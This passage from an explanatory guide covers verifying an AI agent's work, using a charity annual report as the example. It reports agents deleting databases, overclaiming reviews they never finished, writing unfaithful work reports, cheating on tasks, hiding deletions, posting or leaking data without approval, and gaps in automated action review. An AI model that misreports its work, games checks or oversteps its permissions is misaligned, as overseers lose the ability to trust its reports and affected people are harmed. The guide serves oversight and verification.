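After the deletion, someone asked the agent to explain what it had done, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Euronews (2026) quotes its statement that "you never asked me to delete anything". A language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened, so the record of commands is better evidence than the agent's explanation, which news reports treated as a confession.

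Press reports disagree about the recovery. Tom's Hardware reported that PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and lost everything newer. Mallett (2026) says in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that PocketOS recovered its data two days later, after a 30-hour outage. That article wrongly describes Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, so it isn't very reliable on details. Particle.news, a news aggregator, says that Railway reported a recovery and added a delay before deletions take effect. The accounts would be consistent if PocketOS first used the old backup and Railway later retrieved the newer data.

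Comparing files would have come too late here, because customers were already without their bookings. A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and a recent backup with another provider would have made it much less serious. Railway's delay is a sensible precaution because it gives people time to notice a mistake, whoever makes it.

#### The television series

In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. Unnamed sources said that Mastiff, the production company, had given the agent access to its server. They put the loss at hundreds of days' work, according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026). English-language articles such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* quickly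 spread the story.

TV4, the broadcaster, disputes that an AI agent deleted the files. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said at first that the cause was unclear. TV4 then investigated and concluded that someone at the production company had made a mistake and that AI was not involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but its finding is on the record, while the claim about an agent comes from people whom readers can't identify. This evidence doesn't support citing the case as an example of an agent deleting files.

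In both accounts, the edit disappeared and could not be restored. Lindqvist said the backup had not worked. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, but TV4 had to move the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Testing whether the backup could be restored would have been worthwhile, whoever deleted the files.

People can blame an agent wrongly in smaller cases too. One developer accused Claude Code of repeatedly discarding unsaved work, then discovered that one of their own tools was resetting the folder. A log of each command and its time helps settle such questions.

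#### The professor's lecture notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that when he returned from lunch, it had deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus. The coverage relies on Baude's own posts, including a picture of the agent's message. Baude has not said which model or app he used, according to Cross, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was a misread instruction, a faulty tool or something else.

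The agent's message did admit the deletion. PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026) gives a Polish translation, in which the agent also states that nobody can restore the files. That was wrong, because Dropbox had kept earlier versions. An agent may not know about copies it cannot access, so a user who gets such a message should stop the agent and check the recycle bin, the version history and any backups before concluding that the files are lost.

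The agent only needed to change one set of notes to renumber the pages. If Baude had given it a copy of those notes in a separate folder, it would have had no reason to access his syllabus. Comparing his files before and after the task would have revealed the deletion even without the agent's message. This check is useful because an agent that deletes a file by mistake may not know it did.

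## Checking the accuracy of what will be published

The analyst now knows which files the agent changed, but comparing files cannot show whether a new sentence is true. The analyst should check all 60 factual claims in the annual report, even if the agent ended the job with a message that it had already checked them against the charity's records.

### Why the agent's own report is not evidence

An agent's final message can describe work the agent never did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave 12 models five jobs that each involved reviewing a whole folder, such as a security audit or a plan based on a software team's backlog. Each folder was small enough to fit in the model's context window. They planted defects in the files and asked the agents to explain what their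 review had covered.

The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

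Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding, and companies have since released newer models, so the percentages are unlikely to be the same elsewhere. But the charity's job is similar, because the evidence for the report is spread over about a dozen files, and an agent could skip one and still write a fluent summary.

The same problem occurs in everyday programming work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that agents had written for programmers in real sessions against the records of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 37.24% contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support.

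These agents had usually done some real work. In one session, an agent added four items to a six-item to-do list, then reported that the list had grown to 14 items instead of ten. In another, an agent announced that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check it had seen was for the previous version. The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, and found that 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. Evidence that an agent did real work is therefore not enough to show that its report is true.

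Asking the agent whether it cut corners isn't a reliable check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when researchers asked. Some described what they had done but said it was allowed.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

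Cheating rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. The margins of error are wide. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers. The choice of model matters a great deal, but a low cheating rate is no reason to skip the accuracy check, because the test doesn't measure honest mistakes such as copying a figure from the wrong column.

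As in the PocketOS case, the log of the agent's actions is better evidence than its message. If the agent never opened the spending spreadsheet, it can't have checked the spending total against it. But opening a file doesn't prove that the agent read it correctly. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a further step for tests of agents, which is to grade the work again independently and compare the agent's final message with the new result. For an annual report, the equivalent is to check the report against its sources.

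### Going through the claims

The analyst starts by marking everything in a copy of the finished text that could be false. This includes numbers, dates, names, job titles, quotations, references and claims about causes, such as "our advice line reduced evictions". A sentence can contain several claims, and the analyst lists each one on its own line. For example, "We housed 312 households, up from 301 the year before, a rise of 3.7%" contains three.

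The analyst should make this list personally. An agent asked to list its own claims may leave some out, and the analyst won't check a claim that isn't on the list. The agent can still save time by noting the file and cell, or the document and page, behind each claim as it writes. The analyst then knows where to look but still has to check that the figure is there.

For each claim, the analyst opens the source and finds the passage that supports it. Reading a search engine's summary isn't enough, because the summary may contain the same mistake as the claim. If the claim rests on a published study, the analyst first confirms that the study exists by finding it on the publisher's site or in a library catalogue. A working link doesn't confirm this, because an invented title can be linked to a different, real paper. If the source took a figure from somewhere else, the analyst checks the original.

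The next, harder step is to check whether the source supports the claim as worded. A correct figure may be for a different year, a different region or a narrower group of people than the claim describes. The claim may also say that one thing caused another when the study found only that they happened together. These errors are easy to miss because the source is real and contains the number.

The analyst recomputes every total, average and percentage from the original figures. If the share of tenants in arrears fell from 12% to 9%, it fell by three percentage points, or by a quarter, so "a fall of 3%" is wrong. The analyst also checks that both figures in a comparison were counted the same way.

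The analyst compares each quotation word by word with the recording, letter or document it came from, and reads the sentences on either side. The analyst also checks the spelling of every name and whether people still hold the jobs listed in the report.

In the charity's report, some of the results look like this:

| Claim in the draft | What the analyst opens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The charity housed 312 households | The corrected tenancy spreadsheet | Right |
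| It housed 301 the year before | The corrected spreadsheet and last year's report | Wrong: the figure is 298 |
| The number rose by 3.7% | Nothing new: 312 ÷ 298 = 1.047 | Wrong: it rose by 4.7% |
| Each household cost $6,000 on average | Spending of $1,872,000, divided by 312 | Right |
| Half of private renters fear eviction, according to a national survey | The survey's questions and tables | Wrong: the question went only to renters in arrears |

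The restored spreadsheet shows that 298 was correct, because the finance officer had removed three households that staff had counted twice. The agent used the uncorrected version, which gave 301, and so calculated the rise from the wrong starting point. Two of the three errors came from this one source. When the analyst finds a mistake, the next step is to look for every other claim that depends on the same source.

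A report can also mislead when each sentence in it is true, so the last task is to look for what is missing. The analyst compares the new report's headings and measures with last year's. If last year's report included the number of complaints and this year's doesn't, somebody should know why. The analyst also checks the sources for details the report left out, such as a footnote marking a figure as provisional or a bad result in the row below a good one. The agent's log shows which files it opened, and the report is unlikely to mention anything from the others.

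### When checking a sample is enough

If each claim takes five minutes to check, all 60 will take five hours. The analyst might prefer to check 20 at random and stop if they are all correct.

Suppose three of the 60 claims are wrong, as they are here. The chance that a random 20 includes none of them is the chance that all three are among the 40 claims the analyst doesn't check:

(40 × 39 × 38) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 29%

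If 3 of 60 claims are wrong, checking a random sample of 40 has about a 3% chance of missing all three errors. If only one claim is wrong, the sample is much less useful because it is more likely to miss the error.

| Claims checked | Chance of missing all three errors | Chance of missing a single error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 83% |
| 20 | 29% | 67% |
| 30 | 12% | 50% |
| 40 | 3% | 33% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 17% |
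| 60 | 0% | 0% |

These figures hold only if the checker recognises every error in the sample, which people don't always do. They also give the chance of finding at least one error, whereas the charity wants to publish none. Checking 20 claims would find all three errors only about 3% of the time, and checking 40 would do so about 29% of the time. On average, checking 20 would find one error and leave two in the report.

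If someone checks 20 of 60 claims and all 20 are correct, that is also weaker evidence about the other 40 than people tend to think. If six of the 60 were wrong, a random sample of 20 would miss all six about 8% of the time.

Sampling is a good way to judge a large batch in which no single error matters much. If an agent has written 5,000 short descriptions for a library catalogue, a librarian can check 300 at random. If all 300 are right, the error rate for the whole batch is probably below about 1%, and readers can report the mistakes that remain. If several are wrong, the librarian sends the batch back. The sample has to be random because the first 300 entries might all come from one easy section. It should also be larger if errors cluster, as when one bad source affects many entries.

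Every claim needs checking when one error could do serious damage or when nobody can recall the work after its release. This applies to statements about identifiable people, money, law, medicine and safety, and to all quotations and references. The charity's report needs a full check because the analyst is about to email it to 40 partners, some of whom may use its figures in funding bids. For a longer document, the analyst could check all claims of these kinds and a sample of the rest, and an error in the sample would be a reason to check everything.

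### Can a second model do the checking?

Having another model check the work is inexpensive and catches errors, though how many depends heavily on the instructions. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra agents' work reports, along with records of what the agents had done, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.7% of them, and about a fifth of the claims it flagged were false alarms.

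They then built a guided check, FaithDetector, with the same model. It picks out each checkable claim, compares it with the record using a list of common types of misreporting, and gives its evidence. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, with about one false alarm in eleven. The same team labelled the claims used to test it, which may have raised its score a little. The improvement is still large enough to take seriously, and it suggests that a model, like a person, does better when it checks claims one at a time.

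If a model had a 59.7% chance of catching each of the charity's three errors, independently of the others, it would catch all three about 21% of the time. At the guided check's rate of 87%, it would catch all three about 66% of the time, which would still leave at least one error in the report in about a third of cases. This comparison is rough because the study concerned programming, and the record of a session is easier to search than a charity's filing system.

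Different models' errors aren't fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same maker or design tended to share errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using another vendor's model to check the agent's work is still sensible, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

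Giving an AI tool access to real documents reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools that search real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

A second model is best used for an extra check before the analyst starts. It should get each claim and its source, but not the agent's closing message, which might bias it towards approving the work. The analyst asks it to quote the passage that supports each claim, then reads that passage in the source. Claims for which the model finds no support are a good place to begin. The analyst still needs to check the claims the model approves, because the errors it misses are likely to be the ones that look right.

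### Invented citations in court

Courts offer the best record of what happens when people skip this check, because opposing lawyers look up each other's citations and judges publish their findings. The problem became famous in 2023, when a Manhattan judge penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions. It held 149 cases on 9 June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill. New entries had risen from about three a day to about five.

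Some of that growth may come from courts and readers getting better at spotting invented material. The total also doesn't include every false filing. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed. According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves. They may not know how to look up a case or that they need to.

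Experienced lawyers make the same mistake. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The judge in the case warned of "the dangers of relying on the product of AI without verification".

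In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. In 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. One was local counsel, a lawyer who files documents for colleagues from elsewhere. He had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported that the judge fined only the other two, with sanctions of $3,000. Local counsel was still found in violation even though he had little time to read the brief, but taking responsibility for the errors may have spared him the fine.

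Penalties can be much heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Some courts now state the duty in advance. UNC Law Library describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

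Checking that a source supports the claim matters as much as checking that it exists. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Markus Brinsa, a commentator on AI failures, describes a lawyer whose brief cited real cases but quoted words that were not in them. A search for the case names would have found nothing wrong, so someone had to read the decisions. When the lawyer learned of the error, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalise the firm.

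### Reports and research papers

Outside the courts, false references can go unnoticed until someone who knows the field reads them. In 2025 the Australian government published a review of its welfare compliance system that it had paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to write. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee and supplied a corrected version, in which it disclosed that its team had used a language model.

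Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the review's findings or recommendations. That may be true, but a government department that pays for a review needs to be able to see the evidence for its findings. A reader who finds several sources that don't exist has to check the other references too, and so spends the time that the writer saved.

In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented citations in some 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Several expert reviewers had read each paper. The organisers replied, correctly, that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, but the episode shows that a later reviewer can't be relied on to open every source.

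Publishers' rules make authors responsible for checking their papers. Since 2023, arXiv, the website where scientists post papers before peer review, has held everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, however they were produced. Its policy explicitly covers incorrect references that an AI tool introduced, and it does not let authors list such a tool as a co-author. ICLR, a large AI conference, adopted a similar rule for its 2026 meeting and warned that it could reject a paper without review if a model had put false statements in it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, also holds humans responsible for AI-assisted text and asks them to review it carefully, because it can sound authoritative even when it is wrong.

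Most of these bodies also want authors to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure does not reduce the duty to check. An author who declares that a model drafted the literature review is still answerable for every paper the review cites. Like the lawyer in Delaware, a scientist who contributed only one experiment to a paper is also answerable for its references, and should at least ask which co-authors opened the cited papers.

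## Checking for confidential information before sharing

The figures in the annual report are now correct, but the report could still contain information its readers should not see. Before sharing any files outside the charity, the analyst needs to know what they contain and who will be able to open them.

Whether information is safe to share depends on who will receive it. A spreadsheet of tenants is harmless on the charity's internal drive, where housing staff use it every day, but it would be a serious leak on the website. The scholar Helen Nissenbaum calls this idea contextual integrity. People share information in a particular setting, with expectations about who else will receive it. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of leaks in agents' conversations, gives the example of medical data, which a doctor may see but a bank's loan officer should not. A filter that only looks for medical terms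 can't distinguish between these two cases.

### The same report in a different place

Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude Code tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, where anyone could have read it. Automated action review blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

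Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report on the model, describes another case. An earlier version of the model was preparing code-related material for an employee and posted it on a public GitHub page, which the employee had not intended. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions.

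Anthropic's review program now checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination. The analyst can likewise approve an upload to one named destination and tell the agent to stop if the upload fails.

### How well agents judge what to share

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the judgement of 12 agents on 936 office tasks in working copies of apps such as email, calendars and chat, filled with invented data. Each task involved some details the recipient needed and others the recipient should not get. No task asked for the protected details. In one task, a recruiter wanted to send a hiring manager an update about a candidate, and an agent running GPT-6 Astra included the candidate's background check.

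On a single run, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks, so a high completion rate doesn't show that an agent protects confidential information. The program running the model also affected the leak rate. The same Claude model leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

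The researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something, so these rates are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often agents will leak information at the charity.

They also ran each task five times, and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46.0% of tasks. If every task had carried the same 32.5% risk on each run, that figure would have been about 86% (1 − 0.675^5). Leaks therefore depend heavily on the task, but one clean run doesn't prove that a task is safe, which matters when an agent repeats a job every month.

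Agents were better at protecting information that looks secret. On average, they leaked 17.1% of protected credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) reports a similar stress test, with an average leak rate of 67.9% across 15 agents and 117 scenarios. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and message a contact called Nora with what remained. The model sent all 12 items, including private ones about a plumber and a vet. This counted as a leak, though the agent arguably did what the user had asked.

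Goel and Gurevych also tried having the agent state who the recipient was and what would be appropriate for that person before it wrote anything. Across three models, the leak rate on tasks the agents attempted fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the agents included the necessary information more often. A separate model that removed sensitive details from finished drafts also reduced leaks. But it worked without the task's requirements, and the share of drafts with all the necessary information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

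The analyst should tell the agent at the start who will read the report and what those readers may see. Automatic filters are better for flagging passages for a person to review than for deleting them.

### Listing what is confidential

The analyst can't search for confidential material without first deciding what it is. The charity's list might include:

- tenants' names, addresses and case notes
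- details that identify someone without a name, such as the only eviction in a small village
- staff salaries and sick leave
- passwords, tokens and keys
- anything the charity has promised to keep private, such as a donor's identity

People who know the work should write this list. A housing officer will see that a sentence about "a mother of six in the harbour flats" identifies one family, while an agent or a new analyst may not. The list also needs exceptions. Naming a tenant in the report is not a leak if the charity has a record of the tenant's consent and the report includes only what the tenant agreed to.

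### Searching for passwords and personal data

The search should cover the exact files the charity will release. To find passwords and keys, the analyst can use a secret scanner, a program that looks for text that could give someone access to a system. Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix or length, which a scanner can recognise. To find other secrets, scanners look for strings too random to be ordinary words and for nearby clues such as the word "password".

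A scanner can miss a password like "Harbour2026" because it looks like normal text. Agents also create new places where secrets can be missed. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) covers skills, which are packaged instructions for doing a job. A skill's author may write a password into those instructions in plain language, or a program may print one in output the agent reads. Existing detectors don't cover either route.

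GitGuardian, a security vendor, published the largest count of leaked secrets in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). The company scanned 1.94 billion public commits made on GitHub in 2025 and found an exposed secret in 3.2% of those that listed Claude Code as a co-author, compared with 1.5% of all commits.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures, and its figures are slightly inconsistent. It reports 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%, in Claude Code's worst month, but a higher average for the whole year, which is impossible. For much of 2025, Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as other commits, which could explain much of the difference in their rates. By December its rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people working without it. The figures are a good reason to scan long changes, whoever wrote them,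 but weak evidence that agents are more careless with keys than people are.

Secrets also leak from places other than code. GitGuardian found that 28% of incidents inside organisations began entirely in places such as chat, support tickets and shared documents. In early 2026, it detected more than 180 secrets in public workspaces belonging to users of OpenClaw, then called Moltbot. One of those secrets gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation.

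Scanners can usually find personal data with a regular format, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Names are harder to find. The analyst can export the surnames from the tenancy system and search the files for each one, without giving that list to the agent or an online scanner. Common surnames will produce false alarms, and the search will miss misspelt names. Someone still has to read the text, because a description such as "the mother of six" can identify a person without naming them.

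### The hidden sheet of tenants' names

The charity plans to publish the spreadsheet behind the charts with the report, so that partners can reuse the figures. The three visible worksheets contain only totals, but a hidden one lists the names and addresses of all 312 households. A former colleague added that list to count households by district, then hid the worksheet to keep the file tidy.

The earlier checks could easily miss the hidden worksheet. It was in the file before the agent started, so comparing the file with the baseline shows no change there. The accuracy check covered claims in the report, and none of them came from the worksheet's list of names. The analyst could read or print every visible page without seeing the names, but anyone who downloads the file can reveal the worksheet with a few clicks.

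People have made this mistake without AI. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland published a spreadsheet in reply to a freedom of information request. A hidden tab contained the surnames, initials, ranks and roles of all 9,483 officers and staff, many of whom feared for their safety afterwards. Six members of staff had failed to notice the tab, according to a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *PSNI faces £750,000 fine from ICO over major data breach* (2024). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the police £750,000 and said that simple procedures could have prevented the breach (*What price privacy?*, 2024).

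Britain's Ministry of Defence made a similar mistake in 2022 with data on Afghans who had applied to move to the country. Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak* reports that a soldier thought he was sending details of about 150 applicants, but hidden rows brought the total to about 19,000.

In both cases people handled the file before it went out and still missed the data. An agent can post a spreadsheet that nobody has opened.

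Hidden worksheets are only one place to look for confidential information. The table draws on the ICO's *How do we avoid an accidental breach when personal information is hidden in spreadsheets?* (2025) and its companion page on information ‘hidden’ in documents. Document Inspector is a Microsoft Office tool that searches a file for hidden content.

| Where data can hide | How to look for it | What can go wrong |
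|---|---|---|
| Hidden worksheets, rows and columns | Unhide them all, or save each worksheet as plain text (CSV) | CSV covers only one worksheet at a time |
| Cells far from the visible table | Scroll through the sheet, or save it as CSV | Document Inspector misses them |
| Rows that a filter hides | Clear every filter | A reader can clear the filter too |
| Summary tables, called pivot tables | Check what data each one uses | The file may keep that data after someone deletes the original sheet |
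| White text, or text under a shape | Search by colour, or convert the file to plain text | Document Inspector misses both |
| Comments and tracked changes | Show all of them, or run Document Inspector | Someone may have switched off their display |
| File properties and photo locations | Run Document Inspector, and check photos separately | Software adds these details automatically |

The ICO also suggests checking whether a file is larger than expected. This check could reveal thousands of extra rows, but 312 names and addresses add too little to the file size for most people to notice. Converting the spreadsheet to a PDF is not a reliable way to inspect it, because a PDF doesn't show everything in the original.

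The analyst deletes the hidden worksheet and searches the file again for tenants' surnames. Modern Excel files are compressed packages, like Word files, so the analyst unpacks a copy to search its contents. The surnames are still there because a pivot table on a visible worksheet contains its own copy of the list. The analyst therefore creates a new workbook, pastes in only the published figures, adds the charts as pictures and repeats the search, which finds no surnames.

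The report itself has a smaller problem, a comment in which the finance officer named the three households that staff counted twice. Depending on the export settings, the comment could also appear in the PDF. The analyst deletes it, makes a new PDF and searches that version too.

Earlier versions need checking too. In many online editors, anyone who can edit a document can also open its revision history and read, for example, a deleted paragraph about a tenant. Sharing a new copy without the history is safer.

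### Checking who can open it

The analyst then checks where each file is going. For a shared link, the simplest test is to open it in a private browser window without signing in. If the document appears, anyone who gets the link can read it. The analyst should also check whether people with the link can edit the document or only view it. A file saved in a shared folder usually takes on that folder's access settings, so the analyst needs to know who else has access to the folder.

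For the website, the analyst confirms that the upload contains only the PDF and the new workbook. For the email, the analyst opens the attachment from the draft message, since the agent may have attached the old spreadsheet. The analyst also checks any group addresses, because one address can deliver a message to hundreds of people.

A leak can happen inside an organisation too. *CI-Work* (2026) tested agents on simulated office work and found that they generally leaked more to colleagues than to outsiders, and more to managers than to junior staff. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) found in *PiSAs* that when several people shared one agent, even the best models could not reliably keep information to the users entitled to see it. At the charity, a fundraiser might get case notes from an agent that a housing officer had used that morning.

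In March 2026, staff at Meta could access sensitive company and user data without authorisation for nearly two hours, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. The Information, which saw an internal incident report, wrote that an engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted an answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval, and another employee followed its advice, which led to the exposure. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

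Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data. Its spokesperson told The Verge, in remarks quoted on Slashdot, that the agent had only answered a question and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the problem by doing other checks. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the internal report also mentioned other, unspecified causes.

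The agent posted without permission and its advice was wrong, but a person made the change that exposed the data, so the headlines that called the agent "rogue" overstated its part. None of the reports suggests that the post itself contained anything confidential, so searching its text would probably have found nothing. Checking who had access to the data after the change could have ended the exposure much sooner.

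### What to do after a leak

If a password or key has leaked, the first step is to revoke it, which means telling the service that issued it to stop accepting it. Someone who has already copied it can still use it after the page is taken down. GitGuardian found credentials that still worked after their owners had closed public access to them. When it retested credentials in January 2026 that it had confirmed as working in 2022, more than 64% still worked.

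People put off revoking a key because any program that uses it will stop working. For a small charity, having its website down for an hour is usually better than letting a stranger have access to it. Once the old key is revoked, the analyst creates a new one and asks whoever runs the service to check its log for unfamiliar use.

Next, the analyst removes the material by deleting the file as well as the link to it, asking search engines to drop any saved copies, and asking recipients to delete theirs. Deleting a file from a Git project in a new commit leaves it in the project's history, so the history needs cleaning too. The charity should keep a private record of what was public, along with the agent's log, so it can work out what happened.

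Names and addresses can't be revoked. If the hidden worksheet had reached the website, the analyst would start by taking it down.

Under British data protection law, the charity must then notify the regulator, the ICO, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. It has 72 hours to notify the regulator, and the ICO told a parliamentary committee that this period begins when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. EU law sets the same limit. If the analyst finds the leak at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the charity has until 4 p.m. on Monday. It can report what it knows by then and send the rest later. American states have their own rules and deadlines.

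The Ministry of Defence met the 72-hour deadline, but it didn't learn of the 2022 leak until August 2023, when the data had been out of its control for well over a year. If the charity's list of tenants got out, some tenants might be in danger, such as a woman hiding from a violent former partner. The charity should call those tenants first and tell them exactly which details were public and for how long.

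## Checking messages, purchases and other external calls

The charity's files are now fit for partners to read, but the analyst still has to check what the agent has sent outside the charity and what it is about to send. Unlike an error in a draft, a mistake in one of these external calls, such as a stray email, reaches people who had no part in the task. Often nobody can undo the call, and the agent may finish it before anyone reads the result, so the analyst has to do part of this check before the agent starts.

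### Limits to set before the task

The analyst begins by listing the calls the job requires. This list serves as a baseline for calls, like the one for files. The annual report requires 40 emails and one upload to the charity's website, but no purchases or use of other companies' services.

The agent's access should match that list. The analyst gives the agent access to the charity's website and the few sites where it has to look something up. An agent that works in the user's browser can act on any site where the user is signed in, so the analyst signs out of the charity's bank and gives the agent a separate mail login.

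This job needs no payment card. For a job that does, a prepaid card works better than telling the agent to spend little, because the agent can't spend more than the card holds. A limit on each purchase isn't enough by itself, since 20 purchases of $50 cost $1,000.

Limits on which sites an agent can reach can have gaps. According to Anthropic, Cowork's network settings don't cover web searches, the tool that fetches web pages, or connected apps. Cowork's automatic review also skips any connected app's tool that the user has set to "Always allow", unless the app marks that tool as destructive. Sending a table to a charting app destroys nothing, so if the user has set that tool to "Always allow", the agent could send the table without any review.

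Limits also reduce what an attacker can do with planted text. An agent is most exposed when it can read private data, read material from strangers and send messages out. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) describes this combination as a "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three makes data much harder to steal. The agent doesn't need the web while it prepares the emails, so the analyst can switch off web access for that part of the job.

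### Drafts and test modes

While the agent works, it should prepare messages without sending them. Andrew Lee, whose company Shortwave makes an agent called Tasklet, suggests in The Star's *AI agents* (2026) that a user might let an agent draft any number of emails but stop it from sending any without a check. The safest way is to give the agent a login that can't send messages, because an instruction to write only drafts can fail in the same way as an instruction to stay in one folder.

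Many payment and mailing services have a test mode that returns realistic responses without moving money or sending email. Test and live modes often differ only in the key the program uses, so the agent should have only the test key. The analyst can also send one copy of the mailing to the charity's own address to see how the links and attachment will look to a partner.

If a service has no test mode, an agent can't try out an action on it without changing somebody's real booking or account.

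### Recipient, amount and wording

Before release, a person reads each call in its final form. For an email, they check who is copied and look at the full address, since a mail program may show only a name and two people can share one. For a payment, the analyst compares the account number with the one used for an earlier payment, or phones the supplier on a number the charity already had, because the phone number on the invoice can't be trusted if the invoice is fake.

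The purchase amount should include tax, delivery and any renewal. A tool at $12 a month costs $144 over a year if nobody cancels it. The analyst also checks the wording of messages for promises, because writing "we would be glad to sponsor the event" in an email can cost as much as a payment.

A purchase can meet every instruction and still be useless. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a note from the law firm Goodwin, gives the example of a flight that matches the user's request but leaves an hour between planes to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition. Goodwin thinks that making users review the seller's terms before each purchase would reduce the risk more than assuming their consent, but would make the product less attractive. The review seems worth the extra minute for anything the seller won't refund.

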